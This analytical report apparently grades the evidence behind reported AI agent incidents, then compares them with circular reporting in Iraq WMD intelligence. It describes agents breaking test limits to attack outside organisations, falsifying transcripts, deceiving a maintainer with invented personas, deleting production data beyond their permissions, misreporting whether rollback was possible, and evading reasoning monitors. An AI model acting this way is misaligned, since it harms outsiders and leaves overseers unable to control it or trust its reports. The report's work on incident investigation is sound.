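The events that Anthropic reported in July have held up, but the July post left out some facts and explained others inadequately. Both the omissions and the explanations made the company look better than the later account did. Anthropic attributes this to its wish to disclose quickly, which is plausible, and issuing the correction went against its own interest. Still, this is a reason to treat any developer's first explanation of why an incident happened as provisional.

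For its September assessment, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or worse severity. An automatic filter first looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check but weaker evidence about kinds of incident that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

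### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests other organizations' models before and after release, disclosed Incident 1633. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on seven models in late July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

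Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates AISI's disclosure to August 4, a week after AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic. AISI doesn't sell models, but it has an interest in promoting its mission, and it wrote that this was precisely the sort of behavior it exists to uncover. It emphasized that it had stopped everything within an hour of the alert. It also admitted that the behavior had begun on July 25, three days before the alert, that nobody was monitoring the runs live, and that errors in the instructions had led some agents to think the task was impossible without going out of bounds. AISI was more careful than Anthropic about whether the agents understood that their actions were real, and reported mixed evidence.

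Several outsiders encountered these agents directly, including the maintainer and a member of the public who opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules, but the public knows of this confirmation only through AISI. Part of the exchange was public, so anyone could have checked it. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left behind, which was sensible but probably eliminated most of the evidence an outsider could have used.

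Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35, but these rates are a weak basis for comparing the models because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the nine Mythos 5 runs provide much less evidence than nine independent runs would.

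### Grading the main claims

OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI can all reasonably get a B, because each has published technical work that others can check but also has a stake in how its incident looks. Since all four get the same grade, it doesn't help readers judge which of their claims are more reliable.

| Claim | Originating source and access | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
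| An intruder broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from its server logs; OpenAI, from its transcripts | B1 | They discovered it by separate routes |
| OpenAI's models did it | OpenAI, from its transcripts | B2 | It is an admission against interest, and Wijk and colleagues read many of the transcripts, but OpenAI supplied them |
| The agents mainly wanted the test's answers | OpenAI, from its early review | B4 | Most of the agents already had the answers |
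| Claude models broke into real companies' systems | Anthropic, from its transcripts | B2 | It is an admission against interest, but the victims are unnamed |
| Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation | Anthropic, from the model's written reasoning | B4 | Anthropic's own experiments point the other way |
| Agents in AISI's tests targeted real people | AISI, from its logs | B2 | GitHub's confirmation reaches the public only through AISI |
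| Nobody outside came to harm in AISI's tests | AISI, which cannot see the recipients' machines | B3 | It fits what AISI found, but the recipients would know better |

There is little practical reason to doubt that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so the grade in the second row may seem too low. A strict grader would raise it to 1 if an independent party matched Hugging Face's log against OpenAI's transcripts, event by event. The security firm CrowdStrike has helped OpenAI validate its understanding of what the models did on both networks, but it did so as OpenAI's adviser rather than independently.

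### Whether a test counts as a real-world incident

The OECD's monitor included the Anthropic cases because, according to the AI-generated explanation in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the malfunction directly caused unauthorized access. That conclusion seems right. The security company that lost its credentials had not agreed to take part in a test, and its loss would have been the same if a customer had been running the model.

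The main objection is that these agents had been told to attack something, with the usual safeguards off, so their behavior may be weak evidence about agents in ordinary use. Anthropic found that the misuse filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of its main incidents, and that the safeguard built into its coding product would have blocked two. This is a good reason not to treat six runs in 141,006 as the chance that Claude will attack a stranger, but the victims still belong in a record of harm.

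The AISI case is more borderline because the worst attempts failed. It still belongs in any list that includes near harm, since AISI wrote that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

The US agencies' term "control incident" fits some of these cases better than others. OpenAI's agents broke explicit limits. Anthropic told its agents that they had no internet access but never specified which systems were off limits, and AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access without telling them to leave real people alone. On a strict reading, some of these agents arguably crossed no limit anyone had set, even though they attacked outsiders.

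Database editors could avoid much of this dispute by using separate fields for the setting (a test or ordinary use), the state of the safeguards and the harmed party. More such cases are being reported. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists a Google evaluation in which Gemini reportedly got into three companies' protected systems, and an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent reportedly compromised one of OpenAI's own servers. Only the Google case involves outside victims, and each entry was based on a single report.

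### METR's list and the system cards

Most of what developers disclose about their agents is less dramatic and appears in system cards. These cards are the largest source for METR's list of 44 incidents. Of the 21 cases from Anthropic's cards, 13 involve Claude Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6. Three more cases come from OpenAI's public documents, and none come from any other developer's.

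METR had an AI agent search public documents, then included every individual case with enough detail. A developer that describes thirteen episodes therefore gets thirteen entries, while one that publishes only an average rate, or nothing, gets none. Because the counts depend on what developers publish, they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Mythos Preview was 13 times worse than Opus 4.6. If readers rank companies by these counts, the easiest way for a company to improve its position is to publish less.

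The 18 cases from METR's own tests don't support a ranking either. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and picked the most interesting after what it calls a quick and ad hoc review. That is a reasonable way to collect examples, but it can't show how common cheating is. Outsiders can't check the two anonymous cases against any public document.

METR observes that none of the agents on the list effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But if an agent had successfully erased the evidence, its case would probably not be on the list. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face attack, though mostly crude, suggest that this is a practical concern.

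A smaller problem with the severity scores is that Claude Opus 4.7 helped grade seven incidents involving itself. METR sorts the incidents into four tiers for overreach and four for deception, and Opus 4.7 then scores each one within its tier. This doesn't show that the scores are biased, but having a grader from another developer score the incidents too would be an easy check.

System cards are good evidence that the episodes they describe happened, because their writers can see the logs. But they are poor evidence that nothing worse happened, because the developer chooses which episodes to describe, in a document that also explains why the model is fit for release. Cards can also miss severe behavior. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the reckless behavior seen in the Mythos 5 incident in earlier cards, but it now says its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything this severe.

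### What an outside investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups, and investigating each group requires different records. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an impossible task or a tool with too much access. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent perceives, understands or decides. The researchers draw on aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from the organization down to the individual mistake.

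The summer's incidents involved all three. The contextual causes are the easiest to check, because an investigator mainly needs the agent's instructions, the network settings and a list of its tools. But the public record has gaps even for these causes. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions allowed the agents to use only one intended weakness in each target.

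Cognitive errors are harder to investigate because an investigator needs both the transcripts and the model. Anthropic's researchers drew one conclusion from reading the transcripts in July, then reached a different one after rerunning the models. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. Their account of the motive therefore relies heavily on what the agents wrote, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic. However, they had about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents sent one another, and these were consistent with what the agents did. This makes their account more credible than one based on a single model's reasoning, but nobody has tested it by experiment.

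System factors, such as how a model was trained, are the hardest for outsiders to check. OpenAI attributes the behavior partly to training that had rewarded complex cheating, and partly to training agents to work together, which they then did without permission. An investigator would need training records to confirm this, but those were outside the agreed questions, and OpenAI redacted some of the background on how it had trained the main model. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

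Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep such material and give it to investigators on request, because much of it is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, partly follows this recommendation. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. In July, Anthropic also said it was discussing access to the models, which would allow METR to repeat the experiments that overturned the first explanation.

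## Incidents first told by users or leaked to the press

AI developers have transcripts of what their agents did in tests, but a customer who loses data often has only a few screenshots, and a reporter may have only what an employee is willing to say. In the best-known cases, accounts from customers and reporters have been right that something went wrong, but they are less reliable about why it happened and whether the damage was permanent.

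### Replit and SaaStr

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, discovered the Replit deletion on the ninth day of his project with the agent. On July 18, 2025, he posted about it on X with screenshots of the agent's replies, and LatestLY reproduces some of the posts. The database covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. Such screenshots show what an agent wrote about a deletion, which is weaker evidence than a log of the deletion.

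Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, filled much of that gap two days later by confirming the deletion, which he called unacceptable. He also announced that Replit was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also improved its rollback system and was developing a planning-only mode.

Lemkin later corrected the most alarming part of the story. The agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, making a rollback impossible. He believed this at first, then found that the rollback worked and said so on X. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described the feature, including its effect on databases. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page mentions the agent's false claim about rollback, but its title still refers to "Loss of Production Data". Someone who read only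 the title would probably assume that the data was never recovered.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, published a long post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He described how an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live data the previous afternoon.

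By Crane's account, the agent was working in a staging environment (a separate copy for testing) when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. In nine seconds, the command deleted a storage volume and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data.

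Crane published more evidence than Lemkin had. He included the command with part of the volume's ID, the agent's written explanation, and the first reaction from Railway's chief executive, that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The command is the most useful evidence because Railway could check it against its own records. Anyone can also check Crane's claim about the backups, since he quotes Railway's documentation.

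He was hardly a neutral witness. He wrote while his customers' customers were arriving to collect cars that nobody had a record of, and he had already contacted lawyers and invited reporters to get in touch. He blamed two suppliers at length and said less about PocketOS's own lack of a recent backup elsewhere. He quoted the Railway chief's public reply, then complained later in the same post that the chief had not publicly responded. The slip is understandable after a day and a half of crisis and doesn't affect the main facts, but it is a reason to check his complaints about Railway separately.

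When Crane posted, his latest usable backup was three months old, and after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* reports that the data was eventually recovered. The Good Oil's *AI agent deletes startup database after being given broad system access* (2026) says only some of it was recovered, with Railway's help. Neither gives enough detail to determine how much data PocketOS permanently lost. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists significant data loss and doesn't mention recovery.

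### GPT-5.6 Sol and a founder's Mac

On July 10, 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the tech investor Matt Shumer posted that it had accidentally deleted almost all of the files on his Mac. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) describes a cleanup task in which a second agent, assigned to review the work, deleted his home folder until he stopped it. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that his screenshot showed the deletion command. Shumer acknowledged that he had given the agent full access to his computer. This admission makes his account slightly more credible, because it invited people to blame him.

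OpenAI gave an explanation six days after the post. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as writing that the company had investigated "a handful" of reports. Most commonly, the user had turned on full access and was running Codex without its protective sandbox or automatic review. The model then tried to make a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's files, and deleted the real home folder by mistake.

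Sottiaux's description closely matches Shumer's screenshot, though he was describing a pattern and did not mention Shumer's case in the passage Willison quotes. It fits a second well-known complaint much less closely. Three days after Shumer's loss, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had wiped a live database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), the agent ran some tests and then emptied a table to clean up, but the project's test settings pointed to the live database. The HOME mistake can't explain this, yet the entry also cites OpenAI's acknowledgment of unauthorized deletions, which readers could easily take as confirmation of Lemos's account.

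OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives Shumer's account better support, and it was written independently of his post, which appeared a day later. It describes an employee's session in which Sol had permission to delete three virtual machines, couldn't find them, and ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. This makes Shumer's account considerably more plausible but doesn't confirm that he lost his files.

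Sottiaux also said that such deletions happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). He didn't say how many sessions there were in total, and nobody can work that out from a handful of investigated complaints. The company's emphasis on full access may also need revising. In August, OpenAI removed a way that full access could be turned on unintentionally, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). If this is right, some users may never have chosen the risky setting. But Renascence is a consultancy summarizing a news story, so OpenAI's own technical account would be a much better source.

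### Grading the user accounts

Lemkin, Crane and Shumer all get an F because none of them has a known record of reporting incidents. Replit's agent is also a source, and it gets an E because, according to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had already caught it giving him false information, including in an apology email he had asked it to write.

| Claim | Originating source and access | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
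| Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's live data | Lemkin, who found it gone; Replit, which runs the system | F1 | Replit confirmed it against its own interest |
| Nobody could restore the data | Replit's agent | E5 | Lemkin restored it |
| Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's live data | Crane, who saw the session and the damage | F2 | The published command fits, but no outsider has published a matching log |
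| PocketOS permanently lost three months of records | Crane, writing the next day | F4 | At least some of the data came back |
| Sol deleted most of Shumer's home folder | Shumer, who saw the command run | F2 | It fits OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI did not publicly match them to his case |
| The HOME mistake caused most of the file deletions | OpenAI, from reports it investigated | B2 | It fits Shumer's case, but nobody else has checked the others |
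| Such deletions are extremely rare | OpenAI, which may not hear of every case | B3 | It published no count of sessions |

The first grade is based on the assumption that Masad's staff checked Replit's systems before he apologized. If he relied only on what Lemkin said, the two accounts are not independent and the claim's grade drops to 2.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had carried out the deletion. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many people will read it like a signed statement from an employee.

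When someone asks a language model about its earlier action, it generates new text from whatever is in front of it rather than looking up the cause. That usually includes the earlier commands, their results, its instructions and the wording of the question. It can therefore describe what it did fairly well, using the same record that a person could read. But it may have no access to the internal process that made it choose one command over another, so its explanation of why it did so may be only a plausible guess.

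*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) gives direct evidence of this gap in a much simpler task. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model gave the correct answer, but when asked how it had done the sum, it incorrectly described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

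Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is probably better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it writes afterward, but it can also leave out causes. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, users suggested an answer to a moral question. OpenAI found that Sol's reasoning often discussed the question without mentioning that the suggestion had influenced its conclusion.

Leading questions make an agent's account even less reliable. Lemkin asked Replit's agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" His question already included the deletion, its extent, the lack of permission and the freeze. An agreeable model would probably accept all four and apologize, and it might do so even if one were wrong.

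Some of what the agents wrote was wrong or doubtful. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the database could be restored, which it could have checked. The PocketOS agent said it had broken a safety rule, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume through Railway isn't a git command. A cautious programmer would apply the spirit of the rule anyway, but the agent's claim that it broke the rule is still an interpretation. The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, it was careless with the live data but didn't knowingly destroy it, and "confession" is a poor word for the whole document.

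An agent's explanation of its actions can also shape the human account that seems to support it. Crane wrote that the agent deleted the volume on its own initiative to "fix" a credentials problem, and the agent's explanation also puts "fix" in quotation marks. He may have worked this out from the session before he asked the agent, or taken it from the agent's answer. The Verge warned readers that the chatbot had supplied some of the details.

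Engineers can still use an agent's confession as a lead and look for evidence in the log. The agent that emptied Lemos's database, for example, wrote that it had mistakenly run destructive tests, so an engineer can check the log for those tests. Investigators can also give fresh copies of the model the same transcript, accuse some of them of something that didn't happen, and count how many confess. If most do, the original confession is very weak evidence.

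### Grading people nobody can name

Readers can't look up an anonymous source's record, but the reporter and usually an editor know who the person is, so giving every leak an F would waste some information. A reasonable compromise is to grade the leak on the outlet's record with unnamed sources, then lower the grade by one letter because readers can't repeat the outlet's checks. This is an exception to the rule of grading the originating source instead of the publisher, and it should end as soon as someone goes on the record.

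Reporters often attribute a story to several "people familiar with the matter", who may be engineers who worked on the failure or employees who all read the same memo. The grader has to look for clues, such as a quoted document or a description of someone's job.

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption in December after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had reportedly decided to delete an environment and rebuild it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), from the AI Incident Database, describes Kiro as "reportedly implicated" and states that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in mainland China.

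Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error. It said an engineer's permissions were too broad and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage false, but accepted that the December interruption had happened and that an AI tool was involved. Amazon's explanation is compatible with the leakers' account, since an agent could have chosen the change and the broad permissions could have allowed it. The main disagreement is over whether an engineer with the same permissions would have deleted the environment. Neither side published the records that would help answer this.

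In March 2026 The Information described a leaked internal incident report from Meta about an engineer who had asked an AI agent to analyze a colleague's technical question. The agent posted an answer to an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which for about two hours exposed large amounts of company and user data to employees without permission to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. It also stressed that the agent had done nothing except give an answer.

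An internal report is usually better evidence than an employee's recollection of it. Engineers write such reports soon after the event to help colleagues fix the problem, not to influence the public. But the leaker chooses which document to leak, and a report written to prevent a repeat may contain little about whether anyone misused the data. Meta's point about the agent also matters because, although the agent overstepped by posting, a person made the change that exposed the data. The incident is therefore weak support for claims about agents that alter systems by themselves.

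On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that their companies' strongest unreleased models were too unsafe to release. This report is harder to grade because it is partly about opinions. An employee is an excellent source on their own fears and a fair one on those of close colleagues. A reporter would need a survey, an internal petition or a lot of interviews across both companies to establish that "many" employees share them. Whether the fears are justified is a separate question, and someone who runs safety tests on the models is far better placed to answer it than someone in sales, though "employees" accurately describes both.

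Assuming a B for each outlet's record, the anonymous sources get a C.

| Claim | Originating source and access | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A change involving Kiro interrupted an AWS service | Unnamed people familiar with the matter; Amazon | C2 | Amazon accepts it, but both may rely on the same internal review |
| Kiro itself chose to delete the environment | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | C3 | Amazon's explanation neither confirms it nor rules it out |
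| AI tools were behind a second AWS outage | Unnamed employees | C4 | Amazon flatly denies it and no record has appeared |
| An agent's advice led to exposed data at Meta | An internal report; Meta | C2 | Meta confirms it, but probably from the same investigation |
| Some staff fear that unreleased models are unsafe | Unnamed employees, who know their own views | C2 | They have direct access, but no named source confirms it |
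| Those models are too unsafe to release | Unnamed employees, whose access may vary | C3 | Agents' known behavior lends some support, but outsiders can't test these models |

### Official filings as first sources

A notice to a regulator is more useful to outsiders than a leak because a named organization is accountable for it. Incident 1693 in the AI Incident Database, for example, concerns a breach reported to Spain's data protection authority. Under the EU's data protection law, an organization generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must describe what happened, the likely consequences and its response, and where possible estimate how many people and records the breach affected. It can send details later, but it risks a fine if it doesn't report the breach.

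These requirements help most with the date and scale of the harm, and much less with the agent's role. The law doesn't require the notice to say whether an AI system acted on its own, and an organization that has had three days to investigate may not know. The notice is also the organization's own account, and a regulator doesn't verify it just by receiving it, so a headline saying that a breach "was reported to the authorities" doesn't add a second source. The regulator would become one if it later inspected the logs and published its findings.

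Court filings vary even more in reliability. A complaint is one side's story, written by lawyers to win, and should be rated no higher than the evidence it cites. Later stages of a lawsuit can be much more useful. If Crane sued, for instance, each side could demand documents from the other, and Railway's records might show exactly which token was used to send the command and when. Employees might also have to testify under oath. But most disputes settle before trial, and the parties often agree to keep the most informative documents confidential.

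### Why weak accounts are still worth having

Databases would miss a lot if they waited for a company's statement or an official finding. The public learned of Amazon's December outage from a newspaper about two months later, and Meta confirmed its incident only after someone leaked the report. OpenAI had described Sol's destructive behavior in its system card, but posts like Shumer's prompted the explanation that told users which settings were dangerous. Companies have to consider legal risks and customers' reactions when disclosing incidents, and employees who speak openly may lose their jobs.

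The users people hear from are unusual. Shumer's post reached 4.5 million views, and OpenAI's president offered to help. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student described much the same failure, saying that an earlier model had deleted 700 GB from a laptop after a request to tidy one project folder. The student wasn't famous and got no public reply from a chief executive. The AI Incident Database has only one report about a family that allegedly lost 15 years of photos to Claude Cowork, another agent. Counting only corroborated incidents would exclude most accounts like these, even though the losses they describe may be typical.

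It is better to keep such accounts, usually graded F2 or F3, but leave them out of any estimate of how often agents fail. Users can make their accounts much stronger with little effort, most of all by saving the full session and the permission settings before asking the agent to explain its actions. The next most useful step is to post an update if the data turns out to be recoverable, as Lemkin did.

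## How one source comes to look like many

If 20 news sites repeat a customer's post about lost data and all of them rely on that post, they add almost nothing to the evidence that the data is gone, even though the repetition makes the claim seem more credible. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting.

One source can look like many in two ways. Sometimes several outlets draw on the same source and their readers don't realize it. Readers could easily trace Marcus's newsletter post on agent incidents because it named Axios, but when two newspapers each cite "a person familiar with the matter", they may have spoken to the same person. At other times, a source cites someone else's repetition of its own claim as confirmation. For example, a security vendor might tell a reporter that agents often delete backups, then cite the reporter's article in its next white paper as evidence that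 they do. This can happen innocently if the employee who writes the paper doesn't know that a colleague spoke to the reporter.

The best-documented cases come from US intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion, because investigators later read the internal files and could trace claims back to their first source. The fullest account is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005). President George W. Bush appointed the commission after searchers failed to find the weapons that the agencies had predicted.

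### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). *Misinformed* (Ferguson, 2023) identifies that service as Germany's. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent other agencies almost 100 reports from him.

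US intelligence officers could not question Curveball until March 2004. The foreign intelligence service claimed that he would refuse to speak to Americans and that he spoke no English, although an American who met him for a medical check in May 2000 found his English excellent. The DIA's collectors did not try to check his background. They saw their job as passing on his reports and left analysts to judge him, but the analysts could judge only whether the reports were detailed and technically plausible. An official estimate later described him as a defector the agencies considered credible. They apparently meant that his story was plausible, but an ordinary reader would think they had vetted him. The Admiralty code has separate grades for source and claim to prevent this kind of confusion.

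In that estimate, from October 2002, the agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them, and Curveball's reports were the main reason for the change. The estimate attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources. There were indeed three others, but each had supplied a single report:

- Another asylum seeker contradicted his own earlier statement in October 2003.
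- A defector came through the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The DIA had already warned other agencies in May 2002 that he was a fabricator.
- American officials never learned who had given the last source his information, so they had no way to tell whether it was independent of Curveball's.

Several people had doubts about Curveball, but their warnings rarely reached the officials who relied on him. By early 2001 his handlers were describing him as out of control. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. That autumn, a representative of the service that handled him told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up, and that the service would deny this publicly. The division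 chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed that other sources supported the story.

On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council. The division chief says he had raised the problem with the CIA's director and deputy director, but their accounts differ from his. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders told Powell about the problem.

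Curveball later seemed to confirm his own story. In the spring of 2003, coalition forces in Iraq found two trailers, which the CIA described as probable weapons plants. When Curveball saw photographs of them, he picked out components like those he had described. But American analysts had interpreted the trailers in light of his reports, so his recognition added very little evidence. Investigators eventually concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

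Curveball's reports also affected the judgment on chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons program, until his claims about biological weapons pushed them the other way. Because of this "layering", as the commission calls it, someone who read both parts of the estimate would have seen two alarming findings without knowing that one partly depended on the other.

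Curveball claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records eventually showed that he was abroad at the time. The CIA recalled his reports in May 2004.

### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One contained what the service called the verbatim text of a contract for 500 tons. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a package of documents about the same sale. The documents were forgeries, and the CIA eventually concluded that the three reports were based on them. The reports and the documents therefore could not confirm each other, even though they seemed to come from separate sources.

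State Department analysts doubted the documents that same month. The CIA's weapons analysts didn't get copies for several months, and meanwhile they kept answering officials' questions without mentioning the doubts. In January 2003, Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

The International Atomic Energy Agency recognized the forgery as soon as it examined the documents. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The agency's head told the Security Council on March 7, 2003 that the documents were forged, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The CIA recalled the three original reports in early April, after the invasion began.

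Iraq may still have looked for uranium in Niger, even though the documents were forged. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* reports that a British inquiry led by Lord Butler found Britain had credible intelligence from several sources that Iraqi officials had tried to buy uranium there in 1999. Niger's former prime minister also told an American envoy that he had met an Iraqi delegation that year and assumed it wanted uranium. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* accept that until October 2002 analysts could reasonably think Iraq might be seeking uranium from Africa. But in June 2003 the CIA decided that, without the forged documents, it no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had done so.

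The claim that Iraq sought uranium and the claim that Niger signed a contract for 500 tons need separate grades. The first might deserve a 3, while the second should get a 5. The foreign service said it had other support for the deal but refused to identify the source, so the CIA could not check whether that support was independent of the forgeries.

### Exiles' stories in newspapers and intelligence reports

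The Iraqi National Congress (INC) used US government funding to supply defectors' stories to reporters and officials at the same time. In a June 2002 memo quoted by OODA Loop, the INC's Washington director told Senate staff that the material went to Arabic and Western media as well as to government agencies. The group listed 108 news reports that used it. According to WNYC Studios' *Chalabi in Charge*, the reports appeared in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Times of London and other papers, and news agencies such as the Associated Press spread the stories further.

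An official could therefore read a defector's claim in a classified report, see it again in a respected newspaper and think that reporters had confirmed it. This mistake was more likely because analysts generally didn't know which claims came from defectors linked to exile groups, as Jehl (2004) reports in *Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures*.

No Left Turns' *Pre-war intelligence and the defectors* (2004) quotes an investigation by the Knight Ridder newspapers, which found that many of the allegations came from the same half-dozen defectors. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) also draws on Knight Ridder's reporting, so it isn't a second source for that finding. The INC's own list is better evidence that the stories reached the press, although the group had a motive to exaggerate its influence and some reporters on the list objected to being included.

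Informants also took some of their information from newspapers. Ferguson writes that some exiles admitted to inventing stories based on Western news reports. In a similar case, an informant for the Czech intelligence service said that Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. In December 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney called the meeting "pretty well confirmed". But in the Senate debate *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report* (Rockefeller, 2006), Senator Carl Levin said the claim rested on this one informant. Levin also quoted a DIA paper according to which the informant identified Atta only after his picture had appeared widely in the media, about five months after the supposed meeting. The informant may have been sincere, but could easily have attached a famous face to a vague memory.

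The INC probably misled newspaper readers more than the intelligence agencies. Rockefeller told the Senate that the group had tried to influence US policy with false information, but the WMD Commission found that its defectors had a negligible effect on the agencies' overall assessments. The CIA also found no evidence that the INC had anything to do with Curveball. Circular reporting doesn't explain every mistake about Iraq, either. For example, the agencies' main error about nuclear weapons was misjudging what Iraq wanted some aluminum tubes for, even though they had the tubes' measurements.

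### What the inquiries recommended

The WMD Commission was particularly critical of how the DIA handled the INC defector. The DIA announced in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report or attached the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognize which report it applied to. By July they were using his information again, and it reached both the October estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended the meetings to check the speech, but didn't realize that one of its claims came from this man.

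The commission concluded that agencies need a uniform rule for recalling or reissuing reports from a discredited source. By 2005 the DIA had begun reissuing such reports with a notice electronically attached, and the CIA's director was working on a way to link reports, warnings and corrections across all the agencies. Even with these changes, nobody had a system that tracked which reports each finished paper had relied on, so an agency could withdraw a report without knowing which of its own conclusions needed to change.

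Analysts also couldn't tell from most CIA reports whether a series came from several people or from one person repeating the same thing. Even the president's daily briefings could mislead in this way, since a run of short articles on one topic gives the impression that evidence is growing. The CIA introduced fuller source descriptions in September 2004. The commission also wanted analysts to state when a judgment relied heavily on one source, and to include the doubts about an earlier judgment in any later one that used it.

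The commission was less optimistic about exchanges between countries. Foreign intelligence services often hide their sources' identities for fear of leaks, so several can use the same informant and then appear to confirm one another. The commission thought this partly explained why so many Western services had agreed about Iraq.

People who keep lists of AI incidents could easily adopt most of these measures, because their material is already public. They could attach a notice to the story that wrongly blamed an agent for deleting a season of Swedish television, and send the notice to anyone who had downloaded the record. Such notices matter even more for databases that share data. Source descriptors like those in Directive 206 would also let readers see immediately that ten stories came from one post.

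### How much a copy adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the difference between copies and independent reports matters. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

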